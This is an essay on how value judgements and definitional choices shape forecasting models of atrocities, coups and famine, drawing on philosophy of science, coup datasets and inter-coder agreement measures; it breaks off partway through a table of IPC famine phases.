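The forecaster in the Kestria example could report 12 per cent, 6 per cent or 0.2 per cent without changing any belief about the country, so somebody has to choose which event to report on. Builders tend to give technical reasons for the choice, such as the number of past cases. Critics say any definition of an atrocity reflects a view about which deaths matter. Philosophers of science have debated a more general version of this disagreement since the 1950s, and their arguments help separate the parts of the choice that evidence can settle from those it can't.

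### How sure is sure enough

The best-known argument that scientists cannot avoid value judgements comes from *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953). Rudner argues that because evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want far more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Judging how bad a mistake would be is an ethical matter, so accepting a hypothesis involves an ethical judgement. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

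The International Court of Justice, for example, requires that genocidal intent be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. It demands such strong evidence because the charge is so grave. An aid agency deciding whether to store food near a border has more reason to fear missing a genocide than wrongly predicting one. Training a warning model on court findings applies a standard of proof meant for condemning a state, and the model will learn to count cases with strong but inconclusive evidence as not genocide.

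### Leaving the decision to the user

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses. Suppose tests on a sample make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more certainty than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, so no single verdict on the batch suits both. If the scientist gives them the probability instead, each can weigh it against the harm a mistake would do.

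A forecast already has the form that Jeffrey recommends, and the user only needs a rule for acting on it. Suppose a false alarm costs 1, a miss costs 19 and correct decisions cost nothing. If the event has probability p, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p) × 1 and waiting has an expected cost of p × 19. Acting is therefore better when

p > 1 / (1 + 19) = 5 per cent

In general the threshold is F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, so only their ratio matters. M should include only the harm that acting would have prevented, minus the cost of acting. If an evacuation costs 1 and would prevent harm worth 20, M is 19 and the threshold is 5 per cent. If the evacuation would prevent only half of that harm, M falls to 9 and the threshold rises to 10 per cent.

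Users can disagree about how bad false alarms and missed events are without involving the forecaster. A foreign ministry that expects to lose credibility with every false alarm might treat a missed event as only four times as bad, and so wait for a 20 per cent risk, while an aid agency that can prepare cheaply might act at 2 per cent. Jeffrey's reply to Rudner therefore succeeds for the alarm threshold.

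Rudner had anticipated the reply, objecting that a scientist who announces a probability of 6 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 6 per cent. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. The objection is less troubling for forecasters who answer many questions, because anyone can check how often their 6 per cent events happen. That check is slow for mass killings because there are only one or two new cases a year.

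### Judgements buried in the data

A more damaging objection is that researchers take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report, in steps that the user never sees. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) illustrates this with a 1978 study of dioxin, a pollutant, by toxicologists at Dow Chemical. Pathologists classified the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990, and reported different numbers of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not readily agree, so they decided by majority vote.

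A pathologist who calls every borderline growth in the rats' livers harmless makes dioxin look safer, which harms the public if that is wrong, while calling them all cancerous may burden industry with needless rules. Pathologists are usually not told which animals received the chemical, but here they could not be fully blinded because they recognised other damage in the livers of rats on the higher doses.

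People who label atrocities are in much the same position, and nobody can hide a country's name from a coder reading about its massacres. Suppose the record contains 80 clear mass killings and 40 borderline ones, in which many of the dead may have been fighters. Including the borderline cases raises the average risk the model predicts by half. A user who receives only the final probability can't undo that decision by putting different costs into the formula.

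The remedy that *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) proposes is to state the uncertainty instead of resolving it. Scientists can report ranges, run several models, or make conditional claims of the form "if we accept these error rates, we find that ...". Betz points to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which tells its authors to give a full probability distribution only if the evidence supports one. With less evidence, they can give a range, an order of magnitude or just the direction of a change, and sometimes they should report only that a process is poorly understood.

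Douglas argued in her 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, that an estimate of uncertainty can also be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is another moral judgement. Betz replies that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the claim that plutonium is toxic, and that nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong about a claim that secure. The builder with 40 borderline cases could follow Betz's advice by publishing both results and the list of cases.

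Others doubt that advisers can always do this. John (2015) argues in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that even the IPCC has to "translate" its claims. Steele argues in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* that advisers must make value judgements for practical reasons, including the form in which they have to communicate results. For example, if a ministry wants every country marked red, amber or green, the forecaster has to choose the probability at which red begins. But that is a reason to publish the probabilities alongside the colours, and Betz's advice seems right wherever the forecaster is free to follow it.

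### The event behind the probability

Neither Jeffrey nor Betz shows how to choose the event. Suppose a government uses the 5 per cent threshold for Kestria. It will act on the 6 per cent risk of a mass killing, but not on the 1.5 per cent risk of a killing that meets the legal definition of genocide. It might argue that missing a genocide is worse than missing another mass killing, treat a miss as 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and act at 1 per cent. That is a valid use of the formula, but the government can't judge how bad a miss would be until it knows which event the probability describes.

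A forecaster can leave more of the choice to users by reporting the probabilities of the four Kestrian events separately (5.4, 3.6, 3.0 and 0.6 per cent) and letting each user decide which events to count and how much weight to give each. This is probably the best way to apply Jeffrey's idea to definitions. Somebody still has to decide to divide the events by perpetrator and motive and to count only those with at least 1,000 deaths. Dividing the events further also leaves the model fewer past cases of each kind to learn from.

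Betz says his defence does not address the "semantic critique", which concerns the words themselves. Philosophers call a word "thick" if it both describes and evaluates. To call an act "cruel" is to say that it caused suffering and to condemn it, whereas to call it "wrong", a thin word, is only to condemn it. "Genocide" is thick, and so is "coup" in most political arguments. "At least 1,000 violent deaths" is much less evaluative, although leaving out deaths from starvation is still a decision about which harms to track.

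Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, explains what happens when thick words enter statistical research. She calls a hypothesis "mixed" if it meets two conditions:

1. It is an empirical hypothesis about a causal or statistical relation.
2. The definition of at least one of its variables presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic value judgement.

Most of her examples come from the study of well-being. Researchers have found that long commutes are associated with lower well-being, but the finding relies on a view of well-being as pleasant feelings, life satisfaction or good functioning. "A recent coup raises the risk of genocide" is mixed in the same way. Data can confirm or refute it only after somebody has decided whether killing people for their politics counts as genocide, as killing them for their religion does.

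Alexandrova points out that such claims would remain value-laden even if scientists removed every moral consideration from their standards of evidence. Values also play a different role in these claims than they do when a scientist picks a topic because it matters. A chemist may study a poison out of concern for children, but that concern doesn't affect the measured toxicity, whereas the decision to count political victims affects every probability the model produces.

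### Whether an "if" removes the value judgement

The philosopher Ernest Nagel thought that scientists could avoid the problem. To appraise something, in his sense, is to endorse an ideal and judge whether the thing meets it. Scientists can instead estimate how far the thing has the features the ideal specifies, without endorsing the ideal. Alexandrova turns his proposal into a recipe for rewriting every mixed claim as a conditional. A forecaster would say, "If genocide means the intentional killing of at least 1,000 members of an ethnic group, the risk is 4 per cent", without endorsing the definition.

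She replies that somebody still has to choose the definition that follows the "if", and she considers three ways to choose it. Scientists could adopt the definition of the community they study, but its members disagree. They could cover every definition, but there are too many. Or they could leave the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but value questions keep coming up during the research, and scientists often know facts that bear on them. The Early Warning Project's coders face such a question when they decide whether the people who starved a district could "reasonably" have expected widespread death.

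Her objection to covering every definition seems weaker for forecasting than for well-being. A few definitions of genocide and mass killing account for most serious use, and refitting a model takes little work once the labels exist. The conditional form is plainly better than an undefined "risk of genocide" because the reader knows what the number means, though it can't justify publishing that number instead of another.

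Alexandrova would allow mixed claims. She worries about imposition, where researchers build in values that the people concerned have good reason to reject, and inattention, where researchers don't notice the values they are using. She proposes that researchers state their value assumptions, check whether the result depends on them and, if it does, put those assumptions to public deliberation.

A builder can easily check whether the definition matters to a forecast by fitting the same model under several definitions and comparing the rankings. If the same 20 countries come out on top each time, an agency deciding where to send monitors doesn't need to settle what genocide means. Sometimes the definition does matter. In research on well-being, for example, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton found in 2010 that high income improved people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.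 In Kestria the definition matters as soon as the neighbour's troops reach the border, because the forecast of civilian deaths rises and the forecast of mass killing doesn't.

Deliberation is harder to apply to genocide than to well-being. Alexandrova's model is a consultation that Britain's Office for National Statistics held between 2010 and 2012, which asked the public whether its proposed measures gave a complete picture of well-being. Few people have an interest in defining well-being badly, but a government accused of atrocities is one of the parties concerned and has an interest in a narrow definition of genocide. When states negotiated the Genocide Convention, the Soviet Union was among those that opposed protecting political groups, and the final text left them out. Consulting survivors, aid workers and likely users could still reveal harms that a builder has overlooked, but their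 agreement would not bind anyone who did not take part.

### Whether the label measures what it should

Some disputes about definitions are about measurement rather than values, because the parties want to measure the same thing and one of them is measuring it badly. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) offers a way to distinguish these from disputes about values. A "construct" is something that nobody can observe directly, such as a teacher's effectiveness. Researchers "operationalise" it when they infer it from something observable, such as pupils' test scores. "Construct validity" is the degree to which the results are meaningful and useful measurements of the construct. The paper divides it into seven aspects, which apply to atrocity labels as follows.

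| Aspect | Question | Example for atrocity labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | A list of genocides without Rwanda fails |
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? | A count of violent deaths omits people starved in a siege |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other sound measures? | Two lists of mass killings should largely overlap |
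| Discriminant validity | Is it picking up something else? | Recorded deaths may partly reflect how many reporters were present |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that it doesn't include? | Places with mass killings should produce more refugees |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support well-founded hypotheses? | Mass killings should be more common during civil wars |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | A fixed threshold may draw attention to large countries |

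They treat reliability, meaning whether similar inputs give similar outputs, as a separate question. One New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 on such a measure one year and 96 the next, though his teaching is unlikely to have changed that much.

Forecasters usually test how well a model predicts new data. A good Brier score on that test shows that the model predicts its labels well, but doesn't show whether they are the right labels. For example, a program can forecast future arrests accurately and still be wrong about who commits crimes, because the police don't arrest everyone who commits one and sometimes arrest people who haven't.

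The clearest measured example is a commercial program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care (Obermeyer et al., 2019). The hospitals wanted the patients with the greatest medical needs, but the program predicted future medical costs. Black patients had less access to care, so they cost less than equally sick white patients and received lower scores. Jacobs and Wallach report that only 18 per cent of the patients selected were Black.

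Testing the program against its own label would not have exposed the problem, because it predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. Obermeyer and colleagues then trained new models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7 per cent when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

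*Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* presents a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent as the effect of replacing the cost label. In the original study, that rise comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients with sicker Black ones until the gap in health had closed. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* also notes that the study covered only one algorithm at one academic medical centre.

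The hospital case was easier than genocide partly because hardly anyone thought the extra care should go to the most expensive patients as such. The researchers could therefore show that cost was a poor measure of an agreed purpose. People who disagree about whether genocide should include political victims have no such agreed purpose. Jacobs and Wallach say that a dispute is about measurement if people understand the construct the same way, and about values if they understand it differently. They say people should argue about the values openly instead of through mathematics.

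### The case for treating definitions as technical

A defender of technical definitions can point out that some categories simply work better than others. Biologists classify whales with mammals because that explains more about whales than classifying them with fish. If political and ethnic massacres have the same causes, a category that combines them will give better forecasts, whatever anyone feels about the victims. The philosopher W. V. Quine gave this view some support when he argued, against Rudolf Carnap, that choosing a conceptual scheme differs only in degree from choosing a scientific hypothesis, because experience tests science as a whole. (Rudner drew the opposite lesson from Quine, that value judgements run all through science.)

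This is a good argument for testing definitions, and builders should do so more often. But success at prediction can't be the only test, since a builder could then pass by choosing an event that is easy to predict. Although the hospital program predicted costs well, that didn't make cost the right thing to predict. And even if invasions turned out to be much harder to forecast than civil wars, people living next to a hostile country would still want to be warned of an invasion.

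A defender can also say that someone can stipulate a definition without endorsing anything. Cingranelli and Mark (2026), writing in Scroll.in, define a "brutality-based atrocity" as widespread extrajudicial killing of civilians by a government or its agents in a calendar year, along with at least one other widespread abuse, such as torture. They apply this rule to every country. They classify Iran as having a high-level atrocity and the United States as having a medium-level one. Iranian forces killed thousands of people during protests in January 2026, and police in the United States killed 1,313 people in 2025.

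The rule stops analysts from excusing an ally for conduct that would count against an enemy. It can't control what readers understand by "atrocity", which Cingranelli and Mark say carries moral weight but has no legal force. A builder can test how much the word matters by imagining the same data under the name "category B". No finding would change, but far fewer people would object to seeing their country on the list. The numbers are as neutral as the rule, but the choice of name has to be justified separately.

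Courts show most clearly that people can apply a definition without endorsing it. Judges follow a published text, give reasons and take account of earlier decisions. A judge who thinks the Genocide Convention should protect political groups must still apply it as it stands, and a coder can record the ruling without having any opinion about the law. A coder can record a famine under the IPC's published thresholds in the same way. But the states that wrote the Convention made value judgements, and a builder who adopts its definition for a warning system is deciding that those judgements suit this new purpose.

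### Which parts are technical

Once the builder has stated a purpose, evidence can answer many questions about the definition, such as whether there are enough past cases to fit a model, whether trained coders agree, whether the records cover poor countries as well as rich ones, and whether a different definition would change the ranking. Someone who rejects a model's definition of mass killing can still test its forecasts by checking whether events that meet the definition happened as often as the model predicted.

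Choosing what a warning system is for is a value judgement, because nobody can determine from data whether it should cover people killed for their politics, civilians killed by a foreign army or people starved in a siege. How many false alarms to accept for one timely warning is also a value judgement, but the forecaster can leave that one to each user. It is harder to leave the definition of the event to users, because the builder has to fix the labels before training begins.

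Many decisions about definitions are both technical choices and value judgements. The Early Warning Project's threshold of 1,000 deaths needs a technical defence, since a lower threshold would bring in more cases but also more that nobody recorded reliably. The threshold is also a value judgement, because it implies that a massacre of 900 people does not call for this particular warning. A builder who defends it only by the quality of the records has not addressed that judgement, and could partly do so by publishing a second forecast with a threshold of 100.

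## Building the record of past events: coups

People who build models to forecast coups usually download a list that researchers have already compiled, because this is much quicker than reading through seventy years of newspapers. International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy, describes a classic definition with three elements: someone within the state acts, the chief executive is the target, and the method is illegal. It adds that international law has no definitive statement of what a coup is. The best-known lists depart from the classic definition in different ways, so the choice of list changes both how many past coups are counted and what kind of event a model learns to predict.

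### Four definitions

Powell and Thyne, in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, compared 14 earlier studies before writing their own definition. Most of the 14 defined a coup as targeting the national leadership, but they differed on who can carry one out. About half counted only soldiers or security forces, while others included civilian factions and even mercenaries. Powell and Thyne's definition falls between these, counting illegal and overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state's elite to unseat the sitting chief executive.

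The list includes coup attempts by civilians because civilian politicians often start a coup and then wait to see whether the army will join. A military-only list would miss many failed attempts, such as the one by Senegal's prime minister in 1962. An attempt still counts if a foreign government helps, but not if it takes the leading part. Iran in 1953 is on the list because Iranians overthrew the prime minister with the CIA's support, but Uganda in 1979 is not, because the Tanzanian army drove out Idi Amin.

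Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if its leaders hold power for at least seven days, a limit they concede is somewhat arbitrary. One earlier researcher instead asked whether the conspirators installed a government of their own choosing. That test requires knowing what the conspirators wanted, which is hard to determine because coup leaders nearly always say they want democracy.

The Center for Systemic Peace, an American research group, counts a coup as successful only if the new leaders hold power for at least a month. A coup whose junta falls after three weeks is therefore a failure on its list, although Powell and Thyne count it as a success. The list, described in Marshall and Marshall's *Coup d'État Events, 1946-2018 Codebook* (2019), covers forceful seizures of executive power by a faction of the country's elite that substantially change the leadership and its policies. It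 leaves out countries whose population never reached 500,000, so it omits the 1977 Seychelles coup, which Powell and Thyne include.

Chin, Carter and Wright (2021), in *The Varieties of Coups D'état*, introduced a third list, Colpus, to separate coups that only replace the leader from coups that change the ruling coalition. Its definition also covers cases where members of a regime unconstitutionally stop the expected next leader from taking over. In Chad, President Idriss Déby died fighting rebels in April 2021, and the army installed his son instead of the constitutional successor. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* (2023), which uses Colpus, counts this as a successful coup, but Powell and Thyne's wording seems to exclude it because there was no longer a sitting president to unseat.

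The Cline Center, a research centre at the University of Illinois, uses the broadest definition. It counts as a coup any organised effort to remove a national government's executive suddenly and irregularly, or to displace the authority of the highest levels of any branch of government. The organisers can be from outside the state.

The table shows how each list treats four kinds of event that people often call coups. In a self-coup, or auto-coup, a leader already in office seizes extra powers.

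| List | Plots | Self-coups | Rebel seizures | Popular uprisings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powell and Thyne | No | No | No | No |
| Center for Systemic Peace | Yes, marked as plots | Recorded separately as non-coups | Recorded separately as non-coups | Recorded separately as non-coups |
| Colpus | No | No | No | No |
| Cline Center | Yes, as "conspiracies" | Yes | Yes | If organised |

### How far the lists overlap

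Powell and Thyne merged the 14 earlier lists, which gave them 1,259 separate alleged coups. Two or more lists agreed on the exact date and outcome of only 377. They searched newspapers and other records for the remaining 882 and could confirm 73. They then added seven cases that none of the earlier lists contained, for a final list of 457 attempts, of which 227 succeeded. Only 36 per cent of the 1,259 alleged coups met their definition.

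Powell and Thyne found no evidence for about a fifth of the rejected events. Another fifth were plots or rumours, and almost as many were rebel fighting. Self-coups made up 6 per cent and popular protests 5 per cent. Powell and Thyne stress that most of the rejected events fitted what the original researchers meant to record, so the low overlap comes mainly from different definitions and incomplete dates.

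Lists of coups can differ even on widely observed events. In June 2009, soldiers removed President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras, and Congress appointed its own head to finish his term. Powell and Thyne count this as a coup. Marshall and Marshall record it as a forced resignation because, they argue, the army was preventing an illegal referendum and Congress then followed the constitution. They also record the fall of Madagascar's president in 2009 as a resignation after protests and a mutiny, while Powell and Thyne count it as another coup.

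The Cline Center's list of past coup events grew from 943 in January 2021 to 1,161 in February 2026. Version 2.2.0, released in January 2025, added 94 events, including 66 that the Center found among Powell and Thyne's discarded cases. Version 2.2.1, released on 10 February 2026, added 67 more, 47 from examining Colpus and 20 from the annual review of possible new coups.

The Cline Center defines coups more broadly than Colpus on almost every point, so it isn't surprising that it found 66 among the events that Colpus had rejected. The 47 coups that only Colpus lists are more worrying. Since the Cline Center's broader definition would probably have included them, its researchers probably missed them rather than considered and rejected them.

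### What the newspapers missed

In *Sourcing and Bias in the Study of Coups*, Ben Hammou, Powell and Sellers (2023) built a new record for Syria, Jordan and Saudi Arabia from 1949 to 1968 to find events that all the existing coup lists had missed. They did not look at those lists while building it. Their sources, some of them in Arabic, included regional newspapers, memoirs, specialist histories and declassified British and American documents. They found 62 candidate events and then compared them with seven data sets.

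Every successful coup that the three researchers found in Syria was already in at least one data set, and the international press had reported them all. Failed attempts were nearly as well covered. Yet the number of Syrian coups in the same twenty years ranges from eight to 18 (in Colpus) across lists that include only attempts. Because the press had covered these events, the researchers attribute such differences mostly to definitions and ambiguous cases.

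In Syria, Ben Hammou and colleagues found nearly four times as many coup plots as the Center for Systemic Peace or the Cline Center had recorded. Neither center's list included any coup activity in Saudi Arabia, where Ben Hammou and colleagues found 11 events, nine of them plots. In Jordan and Syria, every plot on the two lists had appeared in the *New York Times* or *Keesing's*, a digest of world news, and the lists omitted all the plots that appeared only in specialist sources.

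A model trained on those labels could learn that the Saudi monarchy of the 1950s was safe, even though officers repeatedly conspired against it. But adding plots would not necessarily improve the data, because governments sometimes invent them to justify arrests, which is one of Powell and Thyne's reasons for excluding them. The safest course for a forecaster is probably to predict attempts and to treat recorded plots as a partial measure of both conspiracy and press coverage.

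Powell and Thyne tested their list for bias by checking whether unverifiable claims were concentrated in particular regions, and found no significant pattern. Ben Hammou and colleagues, including Powell, point out a flaw in that test. If the new list and the old ones rely on the same Western newspapers, they will miss the same events, and agreement between them shows only that they share a bias.

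### The classification of 6 January 2021

Supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, while Congress was certifying Joe Biden's victory in the presidential election. The Cline Center applied the five criteria it uses for every case:

1. Some person or persons must have initiated the event.
2. The target must have real power over national policy.
3. The event must credibly threaten the position of those in power.
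4. The method must be illegal or irregular, and its purpose must be to seize, remove or disempower the target.
5. The effort must be organised.

Two days after the attack, the Center said in a provisional statement that the first three criteria were clearly met. It could not yet tell whether the attackers wanted to change who controlled the government or only to disrupt it, or whether they had organised beforehand.

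The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Coup* (27 January 2021) classified the attack on the US Capitol as an "attempted dissident coup", the Center's term for a coup attempt by a small group of discontented people, who may be civilians. Its researchers reviewed court documents, first-hand accounts and video, and concluded that one or more groups had planned and equipped themselves for violence, and that some meant to take over Congress's power to certify the election so that Trump could stay in office. The researchers added that clear evidence of the executive branch's involvement would make the event an attempted auto-coup as well.

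The Center added that label on 15 December 2022. The Cline Center's *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup* (2022) cites new evidence, including sworn testimony to a House committee, and concludes that Trump was actively involved in trying to displace the authority of Congress. The Center also kept the first label, since over a third of the events on the list have more than one type.

Critics object first to the definition. Clayton Besaw, a political scientist who worked on a coup-forecasting system, and Matthew Frank argued the day after the attack that it was election violence and not a coup. They used criteria similar to Powell and Thyne's, asking whether the attackers were agents of the state and whether their target was the chief executive. Colpus does not appear to include the attack either. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* lists Myanmar's coup in February 2021 as the only one outside Africa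 between the start of the pandemic and the end of 2022. The Cline Center acknowledges that other researchers use narrower definitions.

Someone could also accept the Cline Center's definition but dispute the facts. Trump denies wrongdoing, and no criminal trial tested his role, because prosecutors dropped the federal case after he won the 2024 election. The finding that the attack was partly organised has stronger support, since juries convicted leaders of the Oath Keepers and the Proud Boys of seditious conspiracy. (Trump granted clemency to nearly all the defendants in January 2025.) I think the third criterion is the hardest to apply.

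Congress resumed its session the same night, so whether the threat was credible depends on how easily the delay of several hours could have grown longer.

The labels an event receives may also depend on how much evidence is available. In the Illinois News Bureau's *Why was the Jan. 6 assault on the US Capitol considered an...*, the Center's director, Scott Althaus, says his team reviewed far more information on the assault than on any other coup. Investigators with subpoena powers don't examine most coups in poor countries, and some of those coups might also receive a second label if they did.

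The choice of type affects forecasts. In the Center's data at the time, 16 per cent of attempted dissident coups succeeded, compared with 75 per cent of attempted auto-coups. A model that used only the type to estimate the chance of success would have produced very different estimates for 6 January before and after the second label.

### Egypt in 2013 and Guinea-Bissau in 2025

Egypt's case was simpler to code. After days of huge protests against President Mohamed Morsi, the army gave him 48 hours to satisfy the protesters. On 3 July 2013 General Abdel Fattah al-Sisi announced on television that Morsi was no longer president, suspended the constitution and named a judge as interim leader. The army acted openly and illegally against the chief executive, and the interim government it installed lasted well beyond a month, so the event meets all four definitions.

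None of the four definitions makes an exception for a popular coup, though supporters of the takeover in Egypt called it a revolution and pointed to the size of the crowds. The African Union, whose rules refer to "unconstitutional changes of government", suspended Egypt within two days. The US government declined to decide whether the takeover was a coup, and a State Department spokeswoman said that a decision was not in the national interest. In October 2013 the US held back some military equipment, still without deciding.

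A builder should record the American position as "no determination", and may need to record other countries' positions the same way. *African coups in the COVID-19 era* observes that the US has hesitated to "call a coup a coup" in countries where it has security partnerships.

In Guinea-Bissau, the facts themselves are in dispute. On 26 November 2025, the day before the electoral commission was due to publish the results of a presidential election, officers announced that they had taken control. They said they had acted to stop a plot to manipulate the results. President Umaro Sissoco Embaló told French media that he had been deposed, and then left the country. A general became transitional president.

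Goodluck Jonathan, a former president of Nigeria who was observing the election, called it a "ceremonial coup", and Senegal's prime minister called it a sham. They suspected that Embaló had arranged his own removal to avoid defeat. If the officers acted independently, the event was a coup under all four definitions. If Embaló arranged it, nobody was really trying to unseat him, so it would not be a coup under Powell and Thyne's definition, though the Cline Center could probably classify it as an auto-coup.

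The Cline Center also made a clerical error in recording this case. It withdrew the data files for version 2.2.1 because they wrongly marked one event as a "conspiracy", meaning a plot that never went ahead. The event's identification number combines Guinea-Bissau's country code with the date 26 November 2025. The center released the corrected version, 2.2.2, a week after the faulty one. Anyone who downloaded the list during that week and kept only successes and attempts would have left out a completed seizure of power.

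### Recording what happened before deciding what to call it

A builder can avoid choosing one definition at the start by recording the facts of each candidate event and working out the labels afterwards. The main steps are these:

1. Collect candidates from several lists, including their rejected cases, and from regional sources.
2. Record who acted, against whom, by what means, whether they moved or only planned to, and with what result, including the number of days they held power.
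3. Give a source and a date for each fact, and enter "unknown" or "disputed" where the evidence requires it.
4. Write each definition as a rule that a program can apply to those facts.
5. Save a dated copy of the facts, rules and labels whenever any of them changes.

Powell and Thyne's rule, for example, returns "attempt" if the initiator is a soldier or a member of the state's elite other than the leader, the target is the chief executive, the act is illegal, and someone visibly acted to take power. It returns "success" if the initiator then held power for at least seven days. A researcher can quickly change seven days to 30 and see which cases depend on the limit.

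The table applies two of the definitions in this way. The verdicts follow from the written rules, but the teams' coders may have decided some cases differently.

| Event | Who acted | Target | Result | Powell and Thyne's rule | Cline Center's rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central African Republic, March 2013 | Rebel coalition | President | President fled | Not a coup | Success |
| Egypt, July 2013 | Army command | President | Removed | Success | Success |
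| US, January 2021 | Organised groups; president's role disputed | Congress | Failed | Not a coup | Attempt |
| Chad, April 2021 | Army command | Constitutional successor | Bypassed | Doubtful | Success |
| Guinea-Bissau, November 2025 | Officers; president's consent disputed | President | Removed | Success, unless staged | Success |

A coup dataset can include extra columns for distinctions that other researchers draw. For example, Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz separate coups "from above", by leading officers, from coups "from below", by officers of lower and middle rank. Someone who has recorded the officers' rank can reproduce that division without searching the newspapers again.

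Recording facts still requires some judgement. The coder has to decide whether an action was illegal, as in Honduras, and whose account to believe, as in Guinea-Bissau. But people who disagree can now find the column in which they differ. Someone who thinks the Honduran army acted lawfully can change that one entry and leave the other facts alone.

Dated copies of a data set matter because labels change long after the event. In February 2024 the Cline Center reclassified an attempted coup in Brazil in December 2022 as a conspiracy. A model of coup attempts trained before then had a positive example that a later one lacked. But in 2025 Brazil's Supreme Court convicted the former president Jair Bolsonaro of attempting a coup after he lost the 2022 election. Because a court can treat as an attempt what a data set records as a conspiracy, a builder needs to store the legal verdict separately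 from the data set's label.

Anyone testing how a model would have performed in the past also needs old copies of the coup list. If the model uses recent coups as an input, a test of its forecasts for 2022 should use the list as it stood at the start of 2022, because a later version would give the model information that no forecaster had at the time.

### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Suppose two sources each judge the same 100 candidate events. The first calls 60 of them coups, the second calls 50 of them coups, and they agree on 45 of those. The full breakdown is:

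| | Second source: coup | Second source: not a coup | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First source: coup | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First source: not a coup | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The sources agree on 45 + 35 = 80 events, so their raw agreement is 0.80. Some of that would occur by chance even if each source handed out its labels at random. The chance that both would say "coup" is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the chance that both would say "not a coup" is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, so the expected agreement is 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the sources achieved:

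κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, 0.60 is at the top of the "moderate" range. The 20 disputed events matter more to a forecaster than the "moderate" rating, because they are a fifth of the candidates and could change the model's weights.

Kappa also depends on which cases are in the table. Suppose the builder puts the same verdicts into a table of 8,000 country-years, with at most one candidate event in each, and all the added rows are coded "not a coup" in both sources. Raw agreement rises to 0.9975 and kappa to about 0.82, although no verdict has changed. A simpler figure is therefore worth reporting as well. Of the 65 events coded as coups in at least one source, 45, or 69 per cent, are coded as coups in both, and adding quiet years doesn't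 change that share.

Another weakness of comparing published lists is that their compilers copy from each other. Powell and Thyne used an early version of the Center for Systemic Peace's list, and the Center later added cases from Powell and Thyne's. The Cline Center drew on both lists. Agreement between these lists will overstate how often independent researchers would reach the same verdict.

A better test is to have two coders independently apply each definition to the same evidence. If the coders agree closely under each definition but the definitions produce different labels, the dispute is about what should count as a coup. If they disagree under a single definition, that definition is unclear or the evidence is poor, and the builder should fix the problem before training.

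### How the definition shaped CoupCast

CoupCast, the forecasting system that Besaw worked on, estimated each country's chance of a coup attempt in the coming month. One Earth Future, an American peace foundation, published it in the late 2010s. The system used monthly data going back to 1950, including the type of government, the leader's time in office, upcoming elections and the time since the last coup. Its labels for coup attempts came from Powell and Thyne's list.

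CoupCast's definition of a coup excluded some dramatic ways in which a government can fall or a constitution can fail, so its probabilities did not cover them. In July 2021, President Kais Saied of Tunisia dismissed his prime minister and suspended parliament, which many people called a self-coup. The Taliban captured Kabul the following month. Both events would count as "no coup" under CoupCast's definition. A low CoupCast estimate for either country could have been reasonable, but it would not have meant that the existing political order was safe.

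A broader definition of a coup raises the count. Powell and Thyne's list averages about 7.5 attempts a year from 1950 to 2010. The Cline Center's averages about 14 events a year since 1945, even though it includes the years after 2010, when coups were less common than in the 1960s and 1970s. Some of the difference comes from plots, which made up 188 of the 975 events on the Center's list as of December 2022. A model trained on the whole Cline Center list would predict nearly twice as many events a year as one trained on Powell and Thyne's, and someone who read both results as "coup risk" might think the world had become more dangerous.

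The definition of a coup also affects which countries a model rates as high-risk. Chin and colleagues found that poverty predicts coups that change the ruling coalition but not coups that only replace the leader. A model like CoupCast, which puts both kinds under one label, has to give poverty a single weight. That weight will tend to be too small for the first kind and too large for the second, so the model may overstate the risk that generals in a poor dictatorship will replace one leader from their ranks with another.

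## Relying on an official classification: famine

Unlike coup forecasters, people who forecast famine rarely have to choose between rival lists, because the IPC's five-phase scale is the accepted standard. Training a model on IPC labels saves a lot of work, but the model also learns the habits of the IPC's analysts, including their caution.

### How the IPC classifies hunger

Analysts in Somalia developed the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) in 2004, and 21 organisations, including UN agencies and charities, now run it. In each country a working group studies household surveys, food prices, fighting and weather. The group then decides by consensus how many people in each area belong in each of five phases.

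| Phase | Condition of the household |
| --- | --- |
| 1, minimal | Meets its essential needs without unusual measures |
| 2, stressed | Eats just enough but can't afford some other essentials |
| 3, crisis | Goes short of food, or avoids this only by using up assets it needs to earn a living |
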